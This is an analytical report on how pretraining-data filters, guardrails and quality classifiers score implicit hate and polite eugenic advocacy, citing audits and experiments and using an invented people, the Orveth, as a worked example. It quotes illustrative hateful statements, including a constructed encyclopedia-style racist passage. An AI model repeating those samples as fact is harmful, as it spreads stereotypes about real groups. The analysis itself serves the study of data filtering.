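Researchers have for years studied a related problem, implicit hate speech, which is coded or indirect language that disparages a group. ElSherief and colleagues built one of the first large datasets of it. They collected tweets that prominent American hate groups and their followers posted between 2015 and 2017, and sorted the implicit hate into six types: white grievance, incitement to violence, claims of inferiority, irony, stereotypes and misinformation, and threats. The threats include calls to take away rights, such as a demand to end all immigration by non-white people.

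Perspective found 61% of the implicitly hateful tweets, and only about half of the tweets it flagged were hateful. ElSherief and colleagues had made the test deliberately hard by first removing tweets with listed slurs or swear words. They then trained several models on the new data. This helped, but the best model, a version of the language model BERT, still found only 73% of the hateful tweets, and 68% of the tweets it flagged were hateful.

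In a sample of 100 of the model's misses, 19 depended on the relation between two parts of a sentence, as in "I like him and he's white", where the offence lies in the implied connection. Essays rely on such relations much more heavily, often across paragraphs. The model missed 5.5% of threats and 36% of incitement. The low figure for threats is weak evidence that open demands to restrict a group are easy to detect, because the researchers found so few threats at first that they used a classifier to find more, and they say examples found this way may be easier than average.

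Commercial services had not solved the problem by 2024. Hartmann and colleagues tested five of them between March and August of that year, using more than five million queries. Each test set was half hateful and half harmless. Civil Comments contains fairly long and mostly explicit comments. SBIC, the Social Bias Inference Corpus, focuses on stereotypes and implicit hate in real posts. ToxiGen consists largely of machine-generated statements without slurs. One such statement is that a person's worth correlates directly with the melanin in their skin, which is about as close as these datasets come to Durnford's style.

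| Service | Hate missed, Civil Comments | Hate missed, SBIC | Hate missed, ToxiGen | Harmless text flagged, ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 8.1% | 25.1% | 51.9% | 7.2% |
| Google | 1.8% | 22.4% | 35.5% | 39.1% |
| Microsoft | 28.1% | 42.0% | 63.9% | 16.4% |
| OpenAI | 25.6% | 53.4% | 33.2% | 5.6% |
| Perspective | 20.9% | 55.0% | 75.4% | 1.2% |

All five services missed more implicit hate than explicit hate. Google's low miss rates are less impressive because it also flagged a lot of harmless text. OpenAI's 33.2% miss rate is doubtful because the 70.3% accuracy reported for the same test implies a miss rate of about 54%. Perspective had an advantage on Civil Comments because Jigsaw, which develops Perspective, published that dataset.

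Perspective's result on ToxiGen depends partly on the threshold. Given one hateful and one harmless statement at random, it scored the hateful one higher 83% of the time. Its scores therefore contain some information about implicit hate, and a lower threshold would catch more of it. The extra false positives could be acceptable in a test set that is half hateful, but scholarly advocacy is rare in a web corpus, so precision there would be very low.

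Hartmann and colleagues masked words in the misclassified texts and recorded how the scores changed, to find which words caused the errors. Names of groups, such as "gay", "jews" and "muslim", often pushed harmless text over the threshold, and pleasant words such as "lucky", "brave" and "health" pulled hateful text below it. For Perspective on one dataset, the five words that did most to hide hate included "rights" and "statistics" but also "door" and "season", so the lists are noisy. If the pattern holds for essays, wishing the Orveth well and praising their courage would lower an essay's score as well as disarm the reader.

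### The 2026 audit of pretraining filters

In a paper published in June 2026, Stranisci and colleagues tested four filters that developers have used on pretraining data, or that closely resemble ones they have used: the Shutterstock list, the Hatebase list, Dolma's FastText classifier and HateBERT, a version of BERT further trained on posts from banned Reddit communities. They took 102,727 English documents from a 2024 Common Crawl snapshot and picked out sentences that mention people by gender or region of origin.

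They compared the filters with three guardrails, language models that check a chatbot's prompts and answers for harmful content. The three are Meta's Llama Guard, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, and MD-Judge, which comes from a group of academic researchers. Each has its own list of harm categories.

Stranisci and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (*p*<sub>o</sub> − *p*<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − *p*<sub>e</sub>)

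Here *p*<sub>o</sub> is the share of sentences on which two systems agree, and *p*<sub>e</sub> is the share on which they would agree by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard agreed fairly well, with a kappa of 0.60, but Llama Guard reached only 0.34 and 0.30 with the other two. Among the filters, the Shutterstock list agreed most with the guardrails, with a kappa of 0.50 for both MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard and 0.25 for Llama Guard. Hatebase, Dolma's classifier and HateBERT agreed only weakly with any guardrail.

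Oddly, a crude word list agrees better with modern language-model guardrails than trained classifiers do. The guardrails may also react to particular words, or the list and the guardrails may both react to sexual content, which is common on the web and which the list was made to catch. Kappa alone can't show which explanation is right.

Of the 257,210 sentences in the audit that no filter flagged, MD-Judge classified 2,948 (1.1%) as unsafe under "representation and toxicity", the category that overlaps most with what the filters are supposed to detect. Stranisci and colleagues count these as misses, but people checked only a small sample of the audit's sentences, so the count rests on one model's judgment. Most of the published examples of sentences that guardrails flagged but no filter did are advertisements for sex work or cannabis. The example closest to this subject, which all three guardrails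 flagged, accuses the Democratic Party of using asylum to bring in "massive numbers of foreigners" as voters. It is blunt partisan writing, far from scholarly prose, but it expresses hostility to a group without using listed words.

The filters and guardrails also treated groups differently. The Shutterstock list flagged 77% of sentences about transgender people and 49% of those about cisgender people, while Qwen3Guard flagged 68% and 44%. The list also flagged 61% of sentences mentioning women and 47% of those mentioning men. It flagged 99% of sentences about Central Americans, and two of the guardrails flagged more than 95%. These rates cover only sentences that at least one filter had flagged, so they don't mean that the list removes 99% of what people write about Central Americans. Not every system showed the same bias. Dolma's classifier flagged slightly fewer sentences about transgender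 people than about cisgender people, and HateBERT flagged almost no sentences about any group.

Two linguistics students then judged whether they would remove each of 500 sentences and what harm might follow either way. They would have kept 88.5% of the sentences flagged by the filters and 91.3% of those flagged by the guardrails. The sample deliberately included many sentences the systems disagreed on, so these percentages aren't estimates of the error rate on the web. The students agreed with each other on 85% of the sentences, but both kept most of them, so they would have agreed on about 72% by chance, and their kappa was only 0.46. Their most common reason for keeping a sentence was practical information (76 cases), followed by political viewpoints (54). They marked only 14 for removal as hate speech or discrimination.

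The audit is good evidence that filters disagree and often remove harmless sentences, but weaker evidence about how they would score Durnford. None of the test sentences came from a set of scholarly advocacy, and every system judged its sentences without the surrounding text. Durnford's first sentence is a statement about school records, and even the last, about preventing births, could be a historian's paraphrase if it stood alone.

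### From posts to essays

Results on short posts can make essays seem either easier or harder to judge than they are. Much implicit hate depends on irony, hints and codes that outsiders don't know, whereas Durnford states the policy openly in ordinary words. In that respect, an essay could be easier to judge than a tweet, at least for a system that can follow an argument.

Classifiers can also miss this advocacy because scholarly essays are long. Comments in Civil Comments average 48 words, while an essay may have 6,000. If a classifier like Dolma's scored the whole essay at once, one sentence about preventing births would hardly change the score. If a developer splits the essay, that sentence has more effect on the score of its piece, but it is scored without the argument around it. OpenAI recommends pieces of under 2,000 characters, or roughly 300 words, for its moderation service. A 6,000-word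 essay would make about twenty pieces, and Hartmann and colleagues found no guidance on what to do when only one is flagged.

### Removing the group and keeping the argument

These filters let calm advocacy through, but they also remove a good deal of harmless writing by and about the groups it targets. Among C4 documents that mentioned an identity, those mentioning sexual orientations were the most likely to be removed by the word list. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* reports a hand check of fifty removed documents that used the words "lesbian" and "gay", and found that 22% of those with "lesbian" and 36% of those with "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual. Dodge and colleagues estimated that the list removed 42% of documents in African American English and 32% in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% in White-aligned English. Their software inferred dialect from vocabulary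 patterns in Twitter data, so the exact rates are uncertain, but the gap is very large.

Commercial services make the same two errors. Hartmann and colleagues examined harmless texts that the services had flagged and found many neutral descriptions of a group, as well as reclaimed slurs and replies to hate speech. A history of the sterilisation of a real people could also be flagged, because it has to name them repeatedly.

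An Orveth woman who described her own sterilisation online might write about sex and swear at the health board. C4's rule would drop her page and keep Durnford's essay. Each such removal increases the essay's share of the corpus's text about the Orveth. C4's rule doesn't select the essay for its quality, but the quality classifiers that most pipelines run next do.

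## Why quality classifiers may favour it

A quality classifier may increase the share of the corpus that Durnford's essay makes up. Developers train these classifiers to find clear, informative writing, and the essay has many features common in such writing. If a filter keeps one page in ten overall but more than one in ten pages of calm advocacy, such advocacy will make up a larger share of the corpus after filtering than before.

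### How FineWeb-Edu scores a page

FineWeb-Edu starts from FineWeb, a corpus in which Penedo and colleagues tried to limit toxic content only by blocking web addresses. They then built the educational filter in four steps.

1. They gave 460,000 random pages to a teacher model, Meta's Llama-3-70B-Instruct, with a written rubric. For each page it produced a short justification and a grade from 0 to 5.
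2. They used a small model, Snowflake-arctic-embed-m, to turn each page into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text's subject and style. This model accepts at most 512 tokens, so it may never process the normative step of a long essay.
3. They fitted a linear regression that predicts the teacher's grade from the embedding. It gives each number in the list a fixed weight and adds up the results. They trained it on 410,000 of the pages and tested it on the other 50,000.
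4. They scored all of FineWeb, rounded each score to a whole number, and kept the pages with 3 or more. Because of the rounding, a raw score of 2.5 is enough.

At the threshold of 3, the classifier's F1 score on the test pages, which combines precision and recall, was 82%. Penedo and colleagues treated Llama 3's grades as the truth, so this score measures the classifier's agreement with Llama 3 and not whether those grades were right.

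Under the additive rubric, a page earns its first point for "some basic information relevant to educational topics" and its second for "elements pertinent to education", even if the page is disorganised. The third goes to a coherent page that is "appropriate for educational use" and introduces "key concepts relevant to school curricula". The fourth requires "a clear and consistent writing style", and the fifth requires "detailed reasoning" and "profound and thorough insights". None of these criteria concerns whether the text is true, whether its sources support it, or what it recommends.

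Durnford's essay is about schools and heredity, so it should earn the first two points easily. The third depends on how the teacher model, Llama 3, applies the word "appropriate". Because Llama 3 had safety training, it might well rate a case for preventing births as inappropriate for a classroom. But it might award the point because the essay is coherent and covers subjects in school curricula. A fourth or fifth point is unlikely, since those go to material simple enough for young pupils. Penedo and colleagues chose that level so that the teacher would not score highly technical pages, such as scientific abstracts, too highly. Salter's article could also lose marks because its population genetics is technical. A plausible grade for Durnford is therefore 2 or 3, which could fall on either side of the threshold.

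Even if the teacher model marked such essays down, the small classifier would have little chance to learn this. If one page in 10,000 were such an essay, the 410,000 training pages would contain 41 examples. The regression minimises its average error over all the pages, and scoring those 41 like the histories and textbook chapters they resemble would barely increase that average.

As expected, FineWeb-Edu contains more pages than FineWeb on education and on history, culture and politics, and fewer on business, entertainment and travel. Penedo and colleagues also trained models on each corpus and measured their perplexity, or how badly they predict a text, on other collections. Training on FineWeb-Edu rather than FineWeb lowered perplexity from 12.2 to 10.2 on a collection of academic papers and raised it from 18.3 to 20.8 on an incel forum. Perplexity also rose on 4chan and on Gab, a social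 network popular with the far right. The filter seems to remove a good deal of crude hatred, which is welcome, and to favour the register in which Durnford writes.

However, perplexity on a collection of books rose slightly, from 22.1 to 24.0, so the filter doesn't favour all long, formal prose. Scanned chapters of Grant or Stoddard may score lower than a short web essay with the same argument.

The rubric is still in use. *Repetition over Diversity* (2026) describes a German corpus whose developers had a newer Llama model grade 500,000 pages using this rubric and new ones for coherence and information value. Some developers handle harm separately. *Building High-Quality Datasets for Portuguese LLMs* (2025) describes a corpus in which every document has one score for educational content and another for offensive content. Separating the scores is sensible, but it helps with Durnford only if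 the classifier for offensive content can recognise a polite essay as offensive.

### How the DCLM classifier scores a page

*DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang et al., 2024) compared ways of filtering web text by training a model on each filtered corpus and testing it on benchmarks. The best filter was a FastText classifier, the same simple kind of model that Dolma used to detect toxic sentences. Its 400,000 training examples were half reference texts, which it should score highly, and half random web pages.

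The reference texts came from OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of machine-written instructions and answers, and Explain Like I'm Five, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Li and colleagues took each forum question with its highest-scoring answer. The classifier counts single words and pairs of neighbouring words, and scores each page by the estimated probability that it belongs with the reference texts. Li and colleagues kept the highest-scoring 10% of documents.

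This design has no rubric, and nobody grades any page. Reddit users may have voted for accurate answers and against bigoted ones, but the classifier learns only which words and word pairs are more common in the winning answers than on the web in general. An inaccurate answer that used the same words would score about as well.

According to *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026), this classifier's reference set consists mostly of instructions and answers "rather than encyclopedic or book-style prose", so it may not prefer scholarly essays. Good writing does not guarantee a high score either. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) points out that the random web pages used as bad examples include a substantial amount of well-formed text. The filter might therefore reject the eugenicist Durnford's writing for its 1938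 idiom and bracketed references. It could still keep a modern newsletter post that explains in simple steps why national IQs supposedly differ, because such a post is much closer to a popular Reddit answer.

Li and colleagues tested one filter that took harm into account. AskLLM asks a language model a few questions about a page, the last of which is "Is it free from harmful content?" The model should answer yes if the page meets most of the criteria, so a harmful page that met all the others could still pass. On a core set of 22 benchmark tasks, a small model trained on pages chosen by AskLLM scored 28.6, compared with 27.5 without this extra filtering and 30.2 with FastText. Li and colleagues dropped AskLLM because it did worse than FastText and cost more to run. The core tasks test things like science knowledge and reading comprehension, so removing racist essays would have done little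 to raise a filter's score.

### What a high score means

A classifier of the DCLM type estimates a ratio. Let *p*<sub>ref</sub> be the probability of a text among the reference texts and *p*<sub>web</sub> its probability on the web. A perfect classifier trained on equal numbers of each would give the score

*s* = *p*<sub>ref</sub> / (*p*<sub>ref</sub> + *p*<sub>web</sub>)

Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026) point out in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* that to score well, a page has to resemble the reference texts and also differ from the bulk of the web. Suppose that one kind of page makes up 2% of the reference texts and 4% of the web, and another makes up 0.2% of the reference texts and 0.05% of the web. The first is ten times as common among the reference texts, but it scores 0.33 and the second scores 0.80.

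Nait Saada and colleagues confirmed this by training models on increasingly strict selections. The models did better on benchmarks, but with several reference sets they became worse at predicting the reference texts. The researchers' explanation is that such filters work mostly by removing bad pages. This suggests that Durnford's essay might pass such a filter because it doesn't look like an advertisement or a list of search terms, even if it doesn't look much like a Reddit answer or a textbook.

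The researchers also tested whether the scores measure quality in a more general sense. If so, a model trained on high-scoring pages should predict low-scoring pages better than a model trained on low-scoring pages does. Something close to this happened when they degraded text by shuffling its tokens, but not when they sorted pages by classifier score. They concluded that the "quality" such a classifier captures is closely related to similarity of style or subject.

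### The Wikipedia-style experiment

The most direct evidence that style affects the scores comes from a May 2026 paper, *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, by Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz. They had a language model, Qwen 2.5 72B Instruct, rewrite 100,000 random FineWeb pages in the style of a Wikipedia article. They instructed it to keep every fact, date and name, add nothing new, and stay within 10% of the original length. They then scored both versions of each page with the FineWeb-Edu classifier and two classifiers that Nvidia developed for its Nemotron-CC corpus. All three use the same embedding model.

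| Classifier | Mean score, original | Mean score, rewritten | Rewritten pages that rose from 2 or less to 3 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.19 | 1.49 | 6% |
| NemoCurator Mixtral | 1.17 | 1.60 | over 7% |
| NemoCurator Nemotron | 1.18 | 1.59 | 5% |

The paper's abstract gives about 7% for FineWeb-Edu, but the body gives 6%. The body's figure is probably more reliable, because the body lists each classifier separately and gives just over 7% for NemoCurator Mixtral. The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy, which matters little in practice.

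A rise of 0.3 points and an extra 6% of pages can matter because FineWeb-Edu normally keeps only about 9% of FineWeb, measured in tokens. If a similar share of pages passes, another 6% would increase the number admitted by about two thirds. With a stricter threshold of 4, around 1% of the rewritten pages passed the FineWeb-Edu classifier when their originals had not.

Some individual pages' scores changed much more. A review of chocolate and rose tea went from 0.52 to 2.76, which rounds to 3, so the rewritten review would have entered FineWeb-Edu. A chatty post inviting readers to reply to a haiku went from −0.04 to 1.79. A worksheet on binary code, which was already educational, barely changed, going from 4.17 to 4.15. In a second test with 20,000 pages from each of 26 subject areas, rewriting raised the average FineWeb-Edu score in every area.

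Part of the rise is intended, since the rubric gives points for coherence and clear style, and a rewritten page may be easier to learn from. The rewriting model may also have changed some facts despite its instructions, and Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz acknowledge that automatic rewriting introduces errors. But hardly anyone would use either version of the tea review to teach a class, so the classifier must be responding to something besides educational value.

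They also investigated whether the problem came from the small classifier or from its teacher, Llama 3.1 70B Instruct. Three people graded each of 100 pages with the FineWeb-Edu rubric, and their grades averaged 0.77 points lower than the teacher's. The researchers chose the pages from those whose scores changed most after rewriting and balanced them across the teacher's grades, so 0.77 is not an estimate of the teacher's error on ordinary pages. It does suggest that the teacher grades some pages too high, and a classifier trained to imitate it will do the same.

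The experiment changed only the style of ordinary web pages, so it did not test how the classifiers score racist text. It does show that style can change the outcome when the facts stay roughly the same. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz warn that people with an agenda could use this to get text past a filter. Writers around *Aporia* and *Mankind Quarterly* already use an academic style to persuade readers and editors, so they may benefit without having thought about filters.

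### Factual reliability and dialect

Researchers noticed much earlier that quality scores have little to do with accuracy. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022), Gururangan, Card and colleagues rebuilt the filter that OpenAI had described for GPT-3. Like the DCLM classifier, it uses words and word pairs to separate reference texts from random web pages, but its reference texts are books, Wikipedia and pages linked by Reddit users.

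They ran it on about 9,900 articles from news sources that a media-rating site considered factually reliable and 7,700 from sources it considered unreliable. The two groups' scores did not differ significantly (Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, *p* = 0.085), and the samples were large enough to have revealed a sizeable difference. The test measures the largest gap between the two groups' pass rates at any threshold, and with samples of this size, that *p*-value corresponds to a gap of about 2 percentage points. So wherever a developer had set the threshold, unreliable news would have passed at nearly the same rate as reliable news.

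Subject and style mattered much more. In 10,000 opinion pieces from American high school newspapers, a piece entirely about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored about 35 percentage points higher than one about food. Doubling the length of a piece raised its score by 9 points, and using "I", "we" or "you" lowered it by 5. Student opinion pieces are very different from race science, and the GPT-3 filter is now old, but a long, impersonal essay on social policy has all three advantages. An Orveth woman's account of her own sterilisation would be in the first person and perhaps short.

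She might also write in a dialect that the filters disfavour. *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 filters, including quality, language and toxicity filters, on web pages in African American Language and in White Mainstream English. Thirteen of the filters were more likely to remove the African American Language. *Data Caricatures* also estimated how much of it remained in 12 corpora, including FineWeb, where it made up about 0.03% of documents, and FineWeb-Edu, where it made up 0.0009%, roughly a thirtieth as much.

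These estimates are rough. The software that identified the dialect was developed on tweets, and when native speakers checked a sample of its results from C4, they found recognisable features of the dialect in fewer than half. Two of the three filters that didn't disfavour the dialect used Wikipedia as their reference text, which doesn't fit the idea that filters always reward formality. But error seems unlikely to fully explain a thirtyfold drop. The drop also fits the perplexity results, in which training on FineWeb-Edu made predictions of African American tweets more than twice as bad.

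### From pass rates to shares

A filter can discard most documents of some kind and still increase their share of the corpus. The formula given earlier for a class's share after filtering comes from counting documents. If the class makes up a share *s* of *N* documents, and the filter keeps a fraction *a* of the class and a fraction *q* of everything, then *asN* of the *qN* remaining documents belong to the class. Its new share is therefore

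*asN* / *qN* = *s* × *a* / *q*

A filter can discard most pages of scholarly advocacy and still increase their share of the data. If 100 pages in a million are scholarly advocacy, and the filter keeps 30% of them but only 8% of all pages, then 30 remain among 80,000. Their share rises from 1 in 10,000 to 3.75 in 10,000. The 8% is close to FineWeb-Edu's overall rate, but the 30% is invented.

With an overall pass rate of 8%, the share of advocacy grows unless the filter rejects at least 92% of it. A filter that does not measure harm would reject that much only by accident. A harm scorer run afterwards would need to catch 73% of the surviving essays to return their share to its original level. The prompted GPT-4o that Mendu and colleagues tested caught 57% of the pages with ideological harm. At that rate, the share would still be about 1.6 in 10,000.

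A class's enrichment can be at most 1/*q*, where *q* is the share of all data that the filter keeps. A class reaches this limit when all of it passes, so stricter filters allow higher enrichment. Measured in tokens, the limit is about 11.5 at FineWeb-Edu's threshold of 3. *GneissWeb* (2025) describes a version with a threshold of 2 that keeps 5.4 of FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens, which gives a limit of 2.8.

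Benchmark questions, another rare class, have come close to such a limit. *Gaperon* (2025), a paper on a French and English model, tested several quality classifiers on a pool of web documents mixed with benchmark questions. The DCLM classifier placed every question from two well-known tests, MMLU and GSM8K, in the top 5%. If a developer keeps only that top 5%, any leaked test questions become about twenty times as common in the training data. The classifier was not designed to find exam questions, but they happen to resemble its reference texts.

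The effect on what a model learns about a group also depends on the other texts about that group. The table adds three classes to the example. All the figures are invented to show the arithmetic, and the total kept is again 80,000 pages.

| Class | Pages in the original million | Pass rate | Pages kept | Share before, per 10,000 | Share after, per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scholarly advocacy | 100 | 30% | 30 | 1 | 3.75 |
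| Histories and critiques of it | 300 | 40% | 120 | 3 | 15 |
| Crude insults | 500 | 1% | 5 | 5 | 0.6 |
| First-person accounts by members of the group | 200 | 4% | 8 | 2 | 1 |

Here the filter removes nearly all the insults and raises the ratio of histories to advocacy from 3:1 to 4:1. But first-person accounts, which were twice as common as advocacy before filtering, are now much rarer than it. A developer who measured only the corpus's toxicity would see a clear improvement and might not notice this change.

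### Rewriting changes the register

Some developers now rewrite web pages as well as selecting them. According to Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz, Nemotron-CC's developers improved low-quality text after filtering by paraphrasing it in the style of Wikipedia, without explicit limits on what the paraphrasing model could change. This can recover useful information from badly written pages, but it could also put crude text into a register that filters score highly.

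The Orveth insult, for instance, could become either of these passages.

Quality classifiers may favour racist or eugenic advocacy written in scholarly prose because many of them score text by its resemblance to reference sources, without checking whether its claims are true. "Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" describes a filter trained to distinguish WebText, Wikipedia and books from unfiltered Common Crawl. "Whose Language Counts as High Quality?" tested a replica of that filter and found that its scores did not track the factual reliability of news sources. Consider this passage about an invented people: "The Orveth are an ethnic group known for theft, low intelligence and a high birth rate. Some commentators have called for measures to limit their numbers." It presents racist stereotypes as fact and attributes a eugenic proposal to unnamed commentators, but it has the grammar and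 tone of an encyclopedia entry, so a filter of this kind may score it highly.

> In an online comment, a user insulted the Orveth, accused them of theft and called for someone to stop them having children.

The first rewrite makes abuse look like fact because it doesn't attribute the claims to the person who made them. This is arguably worse than the original, which a reader can easily recognise as abuse. The second rewrite is an improvement because it keeps the attribution, so endorsement becomes a report of what somebody wrote.

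The published examples suggest that rewriting preserves attribution unevenly. In the rewritten tea review, "a user" describes the cup as one of the most perfect ever, but a few sentences later the text states without attribution that most of the cup was "subtly sweet and wonderfully floral". This is harmless in a tea review, but in a page about an ethnic group it would make one person's prejudice read like a statement from an encyclopedia.

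How often this happens with hateful text is unknown. Much of the crudest material would fail an earlier filter, and a rewriting model with safety training might refuse the task or soften the page. Developers still have reason to check for harm before rewriting as well as after. A toxicity classifier would very probably flag the original insult, but the first rewritten version contains no swearing or name-calling. Checking early would not help with Durnford's essay, which was polite before any rewriting.

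### A test that nobody has published

No published study appears to have measured how often race-science or eugenic essays pass a quality classifier. The claim that these filters favour such essays is an inference from the rubric, experiments on style, and results for other kinds of text. The inference is fairly strong for FineWeb-Edu, where the essays need only pass more often than the overall rate of about 9%. It is weaker for the DCLM classifier, which may favour simple explanations over academic prose.

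A basic test would be easy to run because both classifiers are public and small. A researcher would collect about 200 pages of scholarly advocacy from many authors and periods, including old eugenic books, *Mankind Quarterly* articles and recent newsletters. People would have to read each page to confirm that it endorses harm to a group. The researcher would add a similar number of histories and critiques, matched for subject and length, and a large random sample of FineWeb. All the texts should go through the same extraction software as in a real pipeline, since leftover menus and advertisements can lower a score.

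The main result would be the pass rate of each set. If 30% of 200 essays passed, the margin of error would be about 6 percentage points, enough to rule out a true rate of 8%. The margin would be wider if many of the essays came from the same few sites. If the essays passed less often than random pages, the worry about that filter would be mistaken. If they passed about as often as the histories, the classifier's scores would depend on subject and register, regardless of what the author endorses. An intermediate result could mean that the small classifier had learned some of the teacher model's tendency to score such essays lower. Differences in style could also produce that result, and only pairs of texts that differ in stance alone could separate these explanations.

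## Document scorers that separate discussion from promotion

A developer who wants to keep the history and drop Durnford's essay needs a scorer that rates documents by what they promote. Three published scorers come close. Arnett, Jones and colleagues built Celadon for old books and newspapers (*Toxicity of the Commons*, 2024), and Mendu and colleagues built HarmFormer for web pages. *Safety Pretraining* describes the SafeLM classifier, named after the language model its developers trained on the scored text.

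All three teams used much the same method as FineWeb-Edu, in which a large model applies a rubric and a small classifier learns to imitate the results. A polite eugenic essay can therefore get through if the rubric doesn't cover it, the large model misapplies the rubric, or the small classifier never learns to recognise such essays.

### What the rubrics cover

Mendu and colleagues apply their three classes (Safe, Topical and Toxic) separately to five kinds of harm: hate and violence, ideological harm, sexual content, illegal activities and self-harm. Under hate and violence, "systematic promotion of racial/ethnic hatred" is Toxic and neutral documentation of extremists is Topical. The Orveth insult is plainly Toxic by this definition. Durnford's essay is harder to place there because he disclaims any ill will. It fits better under ideological harm, where the Toxic class includes "pseudoscientific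 indoctrination".

That phrase covers the essay only if the reader notices that its science is bad. Someone who doesn't could mistake a calm discussion of school records for one of the "academic studies of societal biases" in the Topical class. The phrase also makes the grade depend on the quality of the science, even though the harm lies in the recommendation. An author could start from a correct finding, as Salter does with kin selection, and still recommend something terrible. The published example for Toxic ideological harm is a Reddit thread with swearing in its title, and the Topical one is a BBC page on why some people believe the earth is flat, so neither helps with such cases.

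Celadon's rubric grades a text from 0 to 3 on each of five dimensions: race and origin, gender and sexuality, religion, ability, and violence.

- **0:** the text mentions stereotypes or violence "in an objective way" and does not promote them.
- **1:** it implies a biased belief.
- **2:** it clearly expresses a biased belief, but is not "overly aggressive" and does not actively spread the belief.
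- **3:** it overtly promotes hatred, disenfranchisement or the superiority of one group, calls for violence, or "persuasively describes stereotypes or biases".

Of the three rubrics, this one comes closest to describing advocacy in scholarly prose, because persuasion is enough for a 3 even if the author is polite. But the word "objective" at level 0 is ambiguous. It can mean that an author reports a stereotype without accepting it, as the historian does, or that the style is impersonal, as Durnford's is. A grader who reads it the second way could give Durnford's essay a 0, and one who notices both its bias and its politeness could give it a 2. Wording level 0 as "reports the stereotype without accepting it" would remove most of the ambiguity.

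The SafeLM rubric measures how suitable a text is for "public use, educational environments, or general audiences". It runs from 0 to 5, and the grader gives the highest level that applies. Mild swearing gets a 1, and financial advice without a disclaimer gets a 2. Stereotypes and "prejudiced remarks without aggressive intent" get a 3, slurs and extremist beliefs a 4, and hate speech or "calls to action against individuals or groups" a 5. Durnford's proposal could get anything from 3 to 5, depending on whether the grader sees it as a prejudiced remark, an extremist belief or a call to action.

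This rubric does not exempt reporting. The history could earn a 2 for touching on a controversial topic, or a 3 if the grader counts the sterilisation of four hundred women as a depiction of violence. One of the developers' examples of text to rewrite is an archive page showing a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, with a short factual caption. They turned it into a conversation between a parent and a child. Because they rewrite many flagged pages instead of deleting them, flagging too much is less of a problem for them than for a developer who deletes.

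The grades below come from reading the rubrics, not from running the classifiers.

| Rubric | Insult | Durnford's essay | History |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmFormer | Toxic | Toxic if the grader recognises the pseudoscience, otherwise perhaps Topical | Topical |
| Celadon, race and origin | 3 | 3 for its content, 0 or 2 if the grader goes by tone | 0 |
| SafeLM | 5 | 3 to 5 | 2 or 3 |

If a developer treats every document with a SafeLM score of 3 or more as harmful, the essay and the history could receive the same label.

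### Who supplied the labels

People labelled very few of the documents behind these scorers. The largest human-labelled set is the 491 web pages that Mendu and colleagues used for testing. They began with a million random pages from Common Crawl and used a deliberately broad GPT-4o prompt to pick out about 50,000 with some connection to a harm. From these they took a sample spread across topics, and two in-house experts labelled each page independently. The experts agreed fairly well, with a Krippendorff's alpha (a measure similar to kappa) of 0.77.

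The first step may have kept some calm advocacy out of the test. The researchers had checked the broad prompt on about 200 pages found by searching for the topics in their taxonomy, and it flagged all of them. But pages found this way tend to name their topic, and a eugenic essay about school records might not. If the broad prompt labeled such an essay harmless, the experts never saw it, and the published recall figures don't count it as a miss.

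Arnett and colleagues needed a new scorer because existing ones failed badly on old text. A toxicity classifier trained on web comments scored a biblical passage about forbidden foods 0.99 out of 1, and a French text about church bell inscriptions 0.97. They had people label only 15 passages, all from historical American newspapers. The annotators disregarded slurs and other offensive words so that the labels would reflect bias rather than vocabulary. Most toxicity classifiers learn in the opposite way, and this approach should help with racism expressed politely.

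One of the 15 passages comes from a newspaper feature on the Osage, a Native American people. It describes local high society as "considerably diluted with Indian blood". The passage contains no insult, but the annotators gave it a 3 for race because it expresses white supremacist ideas about racial purity.

Two other labels are less convincing, which matters with so few passages. One passage describes how Black people in the American South did all the manual labour while idle white people talked politics. The annotators noted that the author doesn't support this arrangement and seems critical of it. They still gave the passage a 2 for race, the level for texts that clearly express a biased belief, although their explanation fits a 0. The annotators' published notes also give a report about drunken Native Americans an origin score of 0, but a later table lists the annotators' score as 2.

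The researchers used these passages to refine a prompt and choose a model. Claude 3 Haiku often gave high scores or refused to answer, GPT-3.5 scored too low, and Llama 3.1 matched the annotators best. The researchers then used Llama to label two million passages from 13 collections, creating a dataset called ToxicCommons. Llama's labels don't always separate depiction from promotion. In one published example, police race to stop a group of white supremacists from bombing Black and Hispanic neighbourhoods. Llama gave the passage a 3 for violence and described it as "a clear example of promoting aggressive and violent themes".

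The SafeLM developers had GPT-4o-mini grade pages from FineWeb. Because most of those pages were harmless, the developers added 3,000 4chan posts, 3,000 toxic comments from Jigsaw's collection and 3,000 machine-written statements from ToxiGen to 30,000 FineWeb pages. The ToxiGen statements contain no slurs, so the classifier's training data included some politely worded hatred. But nearly all the added examples are posts, comments or single statements, while most of the longer, tidier pages were safe. An essay like Durnford's resembles the safe examples in length and layout.

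### What the scorers find

Mendu and colleagues labeled three million pages using a second, more precise GPT-4o prompt with worked examples and step-by-step reasoning. They trained HarmFormer on about 250,000 of these pages. HarmFormer is based on Longformer, a small model designed for long texts. The table compares the prompt and HarmFormer with Perspective and HateBERT.

| Scorer | Toxic pages to find | Source of test labels | Precision | Recall |
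|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o prompt | All | Experts | 0.87 | 0.79 |
| GPT-4o prompt | Ideological harm | Experts | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4o prompt | Hate and violence | Experts | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| Perspective | All | Experts | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| HarmFormer | All | GPT-4o prompt | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| HarmFormer | Ideological harm | GPT-4o prompt | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| HarmFormer | Hate and violence | GPT-4o prompt | 0.59 | 0.44 |
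| HateBERT, as published | All | GPT-4o prompt | 0.63 | 0.29 |
| HateBERT, retrained | All | GPT-4o prompt | 0.85 | 0.78 |

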